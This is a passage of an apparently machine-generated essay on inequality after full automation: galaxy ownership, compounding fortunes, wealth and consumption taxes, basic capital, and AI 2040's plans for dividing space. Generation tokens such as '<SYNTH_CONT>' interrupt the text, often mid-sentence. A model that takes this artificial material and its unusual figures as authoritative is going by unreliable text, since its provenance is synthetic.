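| All reachable galaxies | 43 | 20 billion |

The owner of 1,000 galaxies is 1,000 times better off than the owner of one on the linear scale, but only 9% better off on the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic gap is three tenfold steps, the same as between an income of $10,000 and one of $10 million.

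Linear value makes the gap more serious but weakens one argument for closing it. Suppose the owner of 1,000 galaxies gives one to the owner of one. With logarithmic value, the recipient gains about 700 times as much as the giver loses, so the gift raises the total. With linear value, the gain equals the loss, so the case for the gift has to rest on fairness or on giving priority to the worse off.

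People who think the gap matters have four main replies to Mowshowitz and Alexander, and only two of them need linear value.

| Reply | Needs linear value? | Still holds if everyone's needs are met? | Would a secure legal order answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich could live far longer | Yes | Yes, unless a very long life counts as enough | No |
| Wealth is power | No | Yes, because the powerful could take away what people have | Mostly, if money can't change the law |
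| A few owners might waste the universe | Yes, for the total | Yes | Only for the worst uses |
| People care about relative position | No | Yes | No |

### Years of life

The first reply arose from *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario with the $1.6 million dividend. Because the scenario is a recommendation, what it treats as acceptable matters more than it would in a forecast. Its epilogue presents permanent inequality in galaxy ownership as a tolerable part of a very good future. Critics reply that extra rooms in a mansion soon add little to a person's life, but each extra year of life may be worth as much as the one before, and 1,000 galaxies might provide 1,000 times as many years as one.

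That ratio is correct only if a person's life ends because she runs out of energy. One second of an average galaxy's starlight would supply a person at today's rate of energy use for about 25 trillion trillion years, if she could store it without loss. Long before then, the storage or the machinery that keeps her alive might fail in a way that more energy couldn't fix. Extra galaxies would add years only if they also solved that problem. They would more clearly help someone who wanted a much larger mind, which needs more energy for every year of thought.

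Most people's choices also suggest that they don't value their own lives linearly. Someone with linear values would give up one galaxy for a one-in-500 chance of 1,000 galaxies, because the average outcome is two galaxies. Few people would take that gamble, which has a 99.8% chance of leaving them with nothing. People also discount the future. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, an endless life is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years, so extending a trillion-year life a thousandfold adds practically nothing.

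That calculation describes how someone values distant years today. When the owner of one galaxy runs out of energy, she may want to go on living as much as anyone does now, while the owner of 1,000 galaxies still has 99.9% of her own life ahead. Under Frankfurt's doctrine, this gap is acceptable only if the first owner has already had enough years. Rich countries give some reason to doubt that she has. Poor people there rarely die in famines, but some still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. As wealth grows, people find new ways to buy longer lives, and the amount that counts as enough can rise too.

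A secure legal order wouldn't remove this inequality. If it protected the 1,000 galaxies from everyone else, it would guarantee it.

### Power

Mowshowitz accepts one argument against his own position, that enough wealth soon becomes power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who worries that rich people will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news organisations to spread their views. Graham says he could once claim that technology billionaires didn't do these things, but no longer can.

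After full automation, money could buy cognitive ability as well as publicity. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that whoever spent most on running AI systems would have greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. A rich owner could then out-plan a country, including its courts and regulators. If people without capital had also lost their bargaining power, as Rudolf fears, a ruler could halve the payments that political opponents lived on.

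This reply doesn't depend on value being linear in resources, and meeting everyone's needs today wouldn't answer it, because the powerful could stop meeting them tomorrow. But how much they would want to take depends on how they value resources. If everyone else held a millionth of the universe, an owner with logarithmic values would gain almost nothing by seizing it, while an owner with linear values would have a reason to take all of it. The people who accumulate the most may be those who never feel they have enough.

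The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues for an upper limit on personal wealth, partly because very rich people can buy political influence and partly because money they don't need could meet other people's urgent needs. In Mowshowitz's world, most urgent needs would already be met, but the richest people could still buy influence. Robeyns's book *Limitarianism* (2024) suggests a limit of about 10 million dollars or euros per person, but everyone in that world would receive that much in a year. To protect politics there, the limit would have to rise with general wealth, because influence depends on how much more one person can spend than others.

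A legal order could protect property without limiting wealth. Forethought's nightwatchmen, for example, would stop a galaxy's owner from conquering a neighbour's star. But if a few owners could buy enough persuasion to win a vote on the nightwatchmen's rules, they could take other people's property legally. So a legal order answers the argument about power only if it keeps money out of lawmaking.

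### Using the universe badly

Suppose ten people own 99% of the reachable galaxies and leave them idle. The remaining 1% of galaxies could still give everyone else a comfortable life, but civilisation might be only a hundredth as large as it could have been. Anyone who thinks a billion happy lives are a billion times as good as one will see this as an enormous loss, however much the poorest receive.

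For people who care only about those who already exist, the loss is much smaller, because most of the lives the idle galaxies could have supported would belong to people who are never born. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for somebody, their absence may not count as a loss. The levelling-down objection to equality usually rests on the same principle. Someone who rejects equality on that ground will find it hard to object to the idle galaxies, except on behalf of living people who could have used them.

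The argument also needs a reason to think that a few owners would do worse than many. Suppose one person in ten would use galaxies to support happy lives, and the other nine would leave theirs idle. With equal shares, a tenth of the galaxies would support happy lives. If one person chosen at random owned them all, there would be a 10% chance that all of them would and a 90% chance that none would. The average is the same, but concentrated ownership makes the outcome far riskier.

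Concentration could also be worse on average for two reasons. First, the largest fortunes may go to people who care mainly about accumulating, as Trammell suggests. Second, when ownership is widespread, people who want to fill galaxies with happy lives can buy them from people who have little use for them, but a single owner might refuse to sell. Logarithmic values would make her easier to persuade, because giving up 990 of her 1,000 galaxies would take her only from 36 to 34 on the scale above.

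Forethought's nightwatchmen would prevent astronomical suffering, which might be the worst use of a galaxy, but they would also protect an owner who did nothing with her stars. As a partial remedy, Forethought mentions taxes that set aside resources for impartial moral purposes. An owner could then keep most of her property while some of it went to projects she would never have chosen.

### Relative position

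In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander grants that it might bother some people if a neighbour stayed richer than them forever, even if the neighbour's moon were only 20% bigger than theirs. He answers that wealth is only one kind of status. Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai are admired for different things, and people who care about their standing could seek it through something other than wealth.

Mowshowitz cites a review of research in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. This is evidence that gaps don't always make people miserable. But it comes from societies where people can still hope to move up through work, and where the gaps are tiny compared with the one between owning a house and owning a galaxy. A permanent ranking could feel different. However, people may compare themselves mostly with their neighbours and hardly notice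 an owner a billion light years away.

Redistribution could shrink the gaps, but it couldn't give everyone a high rank, because one person can move up only if another moves down. People might also compete harder for fame or beauty if they all had the same wealth. The complaint about rank is therefore weaker than a complaint about losing years of life or political rights, but it would remain even if everyone were comfortable and their property were secure.

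Relative wealth would also affect what people could buy. Even machines that can make more food and build more moons can't make another original Rembrandt or more of the coast where someone grew up. The owner of a thousand galaxies could outbid everyone living on $10 million a year for every place like that on Earth. If the law protected property, a family could keep the house it owned, but a family renting next door might have to leave.

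## 2026: rules proposed to limit the gaps

Limiting these gaps after full automation would require slowing the fastest-growing fortunes, helping the others keep up, or controlling who gets the stars. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one way. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, and that reason would disappear once their work was no longer needed. People also tend to see inequality from inherited wealth as less fair than inequality from wages. But capital would be harder to tax than it is today, because it could grow and move much faster.

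### A tax that rises with wealth

Trammell and Patel's main recommendation is Piketty's: a worldwide tax that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. Consider again the two families who start with equal fortunes and both earn 20% a year. The patient family spends 1% of its wealth each year and the impatient one 3%, so their fortunes grow at 19% and 17%. Suppose the richer family must pay 2% of its wealth a year when it is ten times as rich as the other, 4% when it is a hundred times as rich, and so on. If R is the ratio between their fortunes, the patient family's advantage in growth is

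2 − 2·log₁₀(R) percentage points a year.

This falls to zero when R reaches 10, and from then on both fortunes grow at 17%. The table assumes that the tax doesn't change what the families spend and that the revenue goes to other people.

| Years | No tax | Both families pay 2% a year | Tax rises with the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 500 | 22,000 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 9.7 to 1 |
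| 1,000 | 485 million to 1 | 485 million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

A larger difference in growth needs a steeper tax. If the families saved 80% and 20% of their income, their fortunes would grow at 16% and 4% a year, and the same tax would let the ratio rise to a million to one. The tax would also fail to limit the ratio if its maximum rate were too low. If the rate were capped at 1% a year, the patient family would still have a one-point advantage in growth, and the ratio would keep rising forever.

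The main drawback is slower growth. At a 20% return, $100 saved today becomes about $23,700 in thirty years. If the government taxes each year's return at 10%, it becomes about $14,300, or 40% less. Someone who spends the $100 now avoids this tax, so people have a reason to save less, and growth in a fully automated economy depends on saving. Even if nobody changed their habits, moving money from a family that spends 1% of its wealth to one that spends 3% would leave less to invest.

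### A flat tax on spending

In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel describe a tax on consumption. Everyone pays the same rate, and the government divides the revenue equally. Because the rate stays the same over time, the tax gives nobody a reason to spend sooner.

The tax also does little to stop fortunes from diverging. Suppose the government takes a quarter of everything the two families spend. Each year, the patient family pays 0.25% of its wealth and the impatient one 0.75%, so the family whose fortune grows faster pays a smaller share. Over all time, each family's tax bill is worth a quarter of its present wealth, because it will eventually spend everything it has. Their fortunes still grow at 19% and 17%. The impatient family can live on the equal payments while it sells its capital. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would slow the concentration of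 capital, but that a few owners would still end up with all of it. To prevent this, a tax has to take a larger fraction of larger fortunes over all time.

A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders could meet that condition. But if the rich expected a later government to cut the rates, they could postpone their spending until then. They would also keep control of their capital, and the power that comes with it, until they spent it.

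Trammell and Patel's case for private property depends on that power. If large investors earn higher returns than small ones, breaking up large fortunes makes the economy less productive. Someone who cared only about total output and equal incomes could let the state own all the capital and share out the proceeds. This wouldn't require central planning, since AI entrepreneurs could run competing firms on the state's behalf. But whoever ran the state would control everything.

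### Capital that can leave

Any tax on capital gives owners a reason to move it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but builds every new one in the other country. She will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after roughly a decade if her capital earns 5% a year, or in less than a year if it earns 100%. Moving is even easier if her machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, because she has to replace them anyway.

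Today a factory needs suitable workers, which limits where it can go. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere, and Trammell and Patel expect some owners to try international waters and outer space. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers, so owners operating in space would look to register their spacecraft in a country that promised not to tax them.

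Today, countries can punish tax havens because havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. After full automation, the country with the lowest taxes might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it, so one holdout could undermine an agreement among all the others. Trammell and Patel have only a tenuous hope that AI will solve this by detecting cheating quickly and making threats of punishment believable.

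The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* includes the kind of monitoring such a tax would need. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States, China and other countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them inspect. They do this to prevent an arms race and the spread of dangerous technology, but the same inspectors could tell tax collectors where the machines are. Beyond the solar system, the enforcers Forethought describes could collect the tax. Forethought would accept some evasion there because a few unpaid taxes wouldn't endanger the universe.

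### Land, estates and compulsory spending

A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and owners can't move land abroad. But nobody will want to own a plot that rents for $1,000 a year if the tax on it exceeds $1,000, so the rent limits how much the tax can raise. Natural resources generate only about 5% of income, so even if governments took all of that income and divided it equally, the owners of other capital would still receive 95%. If one person owned all that capital, the Gini coefficient for income would be about 0.95. Tax officials would also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

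Trammell and Patel expect resources' share of income to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the available space. A resource tax could then raise almost any amount, but fortunes might already have diverged. Rules for dividing unowned stars could take effect earlier, because they would determine who owned the scarce resources before they produced most of the world's income.

An inheritance tax does less to discourage saving than a yearly tax on capital does. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned for. They suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn child.

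The estate tax applies only when someone dies. If a generation lasts thirty years, a 45% tax on the richer family's estates cancels a two-percentage-point advantage in annual growth. If people live long enough for estates to change hands only every three hundred years, the rate has to be 99.75%. An owner who never died would never pay the tax, and neither would a trust unless the law taxed trusts separately.

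A minimum spending rule would require individuals to spend a set share of their wealth each year, as American law already requires of charitable foundations. If the minimum were 3%, the patient family would lose its advantage and both fortunes would grow at 17%. Trammell and Patel point out that this amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, but the rule is simple and politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax. It wouldn't address unequal returns. If one family earned 25% and the other 20%, their fortunes would still grow at 22% and 17%.

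The rule could also backfire. Someone with $1 trillion would have to spend $30 billion a year. Trammell and Patel note that she might spend it on things that resemble investments, such as research. She could also fund political campaigns, which would increase the power the rule was supposed to limit.

They also consider a maximum spending rate, which would stop people from using up assets that they and their descendants would always need. People with little wealth would lose some freedom to spend it, but if they had no other income, they might have no way to recover from a spending mistake.

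Other rules would raise the returns of small investors. Governments could let banks invest savers' deposits more freely, though taxpayers might then have to cover more losses. They could make it cheaper for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, or more expensive to stay private. An extreme version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, that governments would regulate like utilities. Even with equal access to good investments, the patient family would still pull ahead because it saves more.

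### Income or ownership

A government that raises the money still has to decide what to give people. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of machines | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Private owners, under laws that voters can influence |
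| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from a public fund | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Each citizen |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines, and a device to shut them down | Each citizen, directly |

Only the last two make individuals owners. A sovereign wealth fund makes citizens collective owners, while a basic income gives them money but no capital. The "citizen's dividend" in *AI 2040* is a basic income whose value rises with the production of computing power, so people share in growth without owning the machines. Universal basic services, such as free food and housing, would give people neither cash nor capital.

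Ownership also helps with capital flight. If a company moves its factories abroad, a government may no longer be able to tax it, but a shareholder still receives dividends. A country that bought shares before its companies left would be better off than one that relied on taxing them afterwards.

The case for giving people capital is partly political. If the state no longer needs its citizens' work, it might stop paying them. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable. But they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee. One possibility is a kill switch, which would let citizens stop the machines much as workers can now stop a factory by striking. Trammell and Ho include the idea to show how far such control could go, and acknowledge that devices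 for destroying critical infrastructure would carry immense risks.

People could instead receive cash and buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might not leave the investing to them. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who wouldn't have bought shares for their own sake, from a few dominant owners. And a single large fund might earn more than millions of small savers could.

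The effect of basic capital on compounding depends on whether people can sell it. Suppose everyone receives $100,000 in an index fund that returns 20% a year. Someone who spends 3% of the fund each year has about $257 million after fifty years, while someone who sells it on the first day and spends the money has nothing left. A basic income would keep paying the second person. Some proposals for basic capital restrict sales for this reason, and people who want to distribute galaxies also disagree about whether recipients should be able to sell them.

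### AI 2040's claims to galaxies

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The scenario's plan for space is in an epilogue and a supplement. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the team kept it out of the main text because they worried that discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

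Readers of the plan describe a system of broad claims in which each person would receive something like a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies, and could trade that claim for assets on Earth. Rich people have more of those assets to offer, so the plan's authors expect ownership of the galaxies to reflect the distribution of wealth before AGI.

According to a critic of the epilogue, the authors considered making people wait before they could sell, though they found even this somewhat paternalistic. They also suggested reserving a tenth of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically. The critic doubts this would work, because people could fake altruism to get a share, and most people who feared permanent inequality would try to get rich instead. The authors warn that if people expect bargaining power to determine their share of space, they will compete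 for power during the transition instead of cooperating on safety.

Most people might not sell. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that there was enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority, even if the others cared only a little about their galaxies. A rough calculation supports this doubt. People today own about $480 trillion, or $60,000 each on average. If buyers spent all of it on the 20 billion reachable galaxies, each galaxy would cost $24,000, and a claim to two would sell for $48,000. Economic growth would let buyers offer more, but sellers would also need the money less. Someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year might not give up two galaxies for a few weeks' income.

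Even if only one person in a hundred sold their claims, a single buyer who acquired them all would own 200 million galaxies, while each person who refused to sell would own two. The refusal of the other 99% would limit the buyer to 1% of the total, but the buyer would still own 100 million times as many galaxies as each of them.

Very low prices could also make the sales less secure. If a few people bought most of the universe for less than 1% of the world's wealth, a later government might call the auction unfair and cancel the sales.

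### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's first alternative is to make each person's share of space non-transferable. Owners couldn't sell it, use it as security for a loan or lease it for a thousand years. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery. The critic argues that if galaxies determine how long people live, selling one is more like these cases than like selling a house.

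This would limit compounding in a way that taxes don't. A patient owner could still use her galaxies more carefully than a neighbour and have more left after a billion years, but she couldn't use her savings to buy his galaxies. With two galaxies each, nobody could own more than a ten-billionth of the whole, however fast their other wealth grew.

The critic supports the ban by citing Russians who sold their stakes in state companies cheaply, but the comparison has limits. The Russians received the vouchers for those stakes in 1992, when prices were soaring and many families needed cash, whereas the people in *AI 2040* would have a generous income. Cheap sales were also only one reason ownership became concentrated. In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from a few banks, gave them stakes in large oil and metals companies as security, and then failed to repay the loans. A ban on selling vouchers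 would not have prevented that. Making claims non-transferable would protect people from bad bargains, but it would not stop a government from giving the best resources to its friends.

A ban would also block good trades. If one person would happily give up a galaxy for a larger house, and another wants to fill that galaxy with people living good lives, forbidding the trade hurts them both, as well as the people who would have lived there. The critic expects few galaxies to stay idle, because almost anyone could find a use for theirs, such as mining it and sending the output home. That could work for nearby stars. But Olson's calculations imply that if colonists travel at close to the speed of light, most of the volume they settle is too far away for even a signal to get back. An owner who stayed on Earth would get nothing from a galaxy there, and under a strict ban she couldn't exchange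 it for one closer to home.

Another commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion would give most of space to a superintelligence that people could trust to use it well. People alive today would get only the share needed to win their support, which the commenter doubted would be all of space. This plan could keep galaxies from going unused without letting individuals own vast regions of space. But a single decision-maker would control most of the universe, so any mistake in its values would affect far more than one private owner's mistake could.

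### Releasing the stars in stages

The second alternative is to divide most of space later. The *AI 2040* supplement mentions releasing 10% of resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. The critic would first release far less, only the stars within 1,000 light years.

The size of the first stage makes a great difference if rich people end up with most of it. Suppose that people divide the first stage in proportion to present wealth and later divide everything else equally among ten billion people. Someone who owns 1% of the world's wealth would get the following:

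| First stage | Richer owner's share of it | Equal share of the rest, per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all galaxies | 20 million galaxies | 1.8 galaxies |
| Stars within 1,000 light years (perhaps 10 million) | 100,000 stars | At least 100 billion stars |

With the 10% stage, the richer owner ends up with about 11 million times as much as someone who got almost nothing in the first round. The smaller stage leaves her with at most about a millionth more. Governments could therefore use the smaller stage to let present wealth decide who gets the nearest stars, if an agreement required it, and still divide the universe almost equally.

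Equal division raises the question of who counts as a person. If people could copy themselves and each copy received a full share, someone who doubled their copies every year would qualify for half of a new stage after about 33 years. The critic suggests treating all copies of one person as a single claimant. This rule is harder to apply once the copies have lived apart for centuries, and it wouldn't stop someone from raising millions of children to share their aims. The critic would treat forcing those aims on the children as a violation of their rights.

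Ordinary families pose a milder version of the problem. Trammell and Patel argue that if a government permanently limited the ratio between the highest and the median income, the groups with the most children might come to dominate, because large families would no longer fall behind. According to notes published by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, a dividend from public resources would need an instantaneous headcount to stop people from having children or migrating just to collect it. Counting everyone once removes that incentive but excludes people born later, and repeating the count to include them brings the incentive back.

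Later rounds would also have to correct for advantages people gained in earlier ones. Someone who had used the first stars to make themselves far more intelligent might win any contest for the next ones. The critic thinks later rounds could fix such problems as they appeared, while a single permanent division could not. But if the early winners gained enough power to write the rules for the next round, they could make the division more unequal.

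MacAskill supports delay for a broader reason. In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, he recommends postponing decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary, to avoid committing civilisation to one path too early. Forethought has also proposed that such institutions should expire unless their members renew them. It cites as a precedent Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and these took effect four years after that.

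Countries that feared a bad deal on the stars might accept a first round on similar terms, knowing they could renegotiate. But if the old rules expired before everyone had agreed on new ones, whoever had the fastest ships could claim whatever remained. The ban on taking unassigned stars would therefore have to outlast any particular rule for dividing them.
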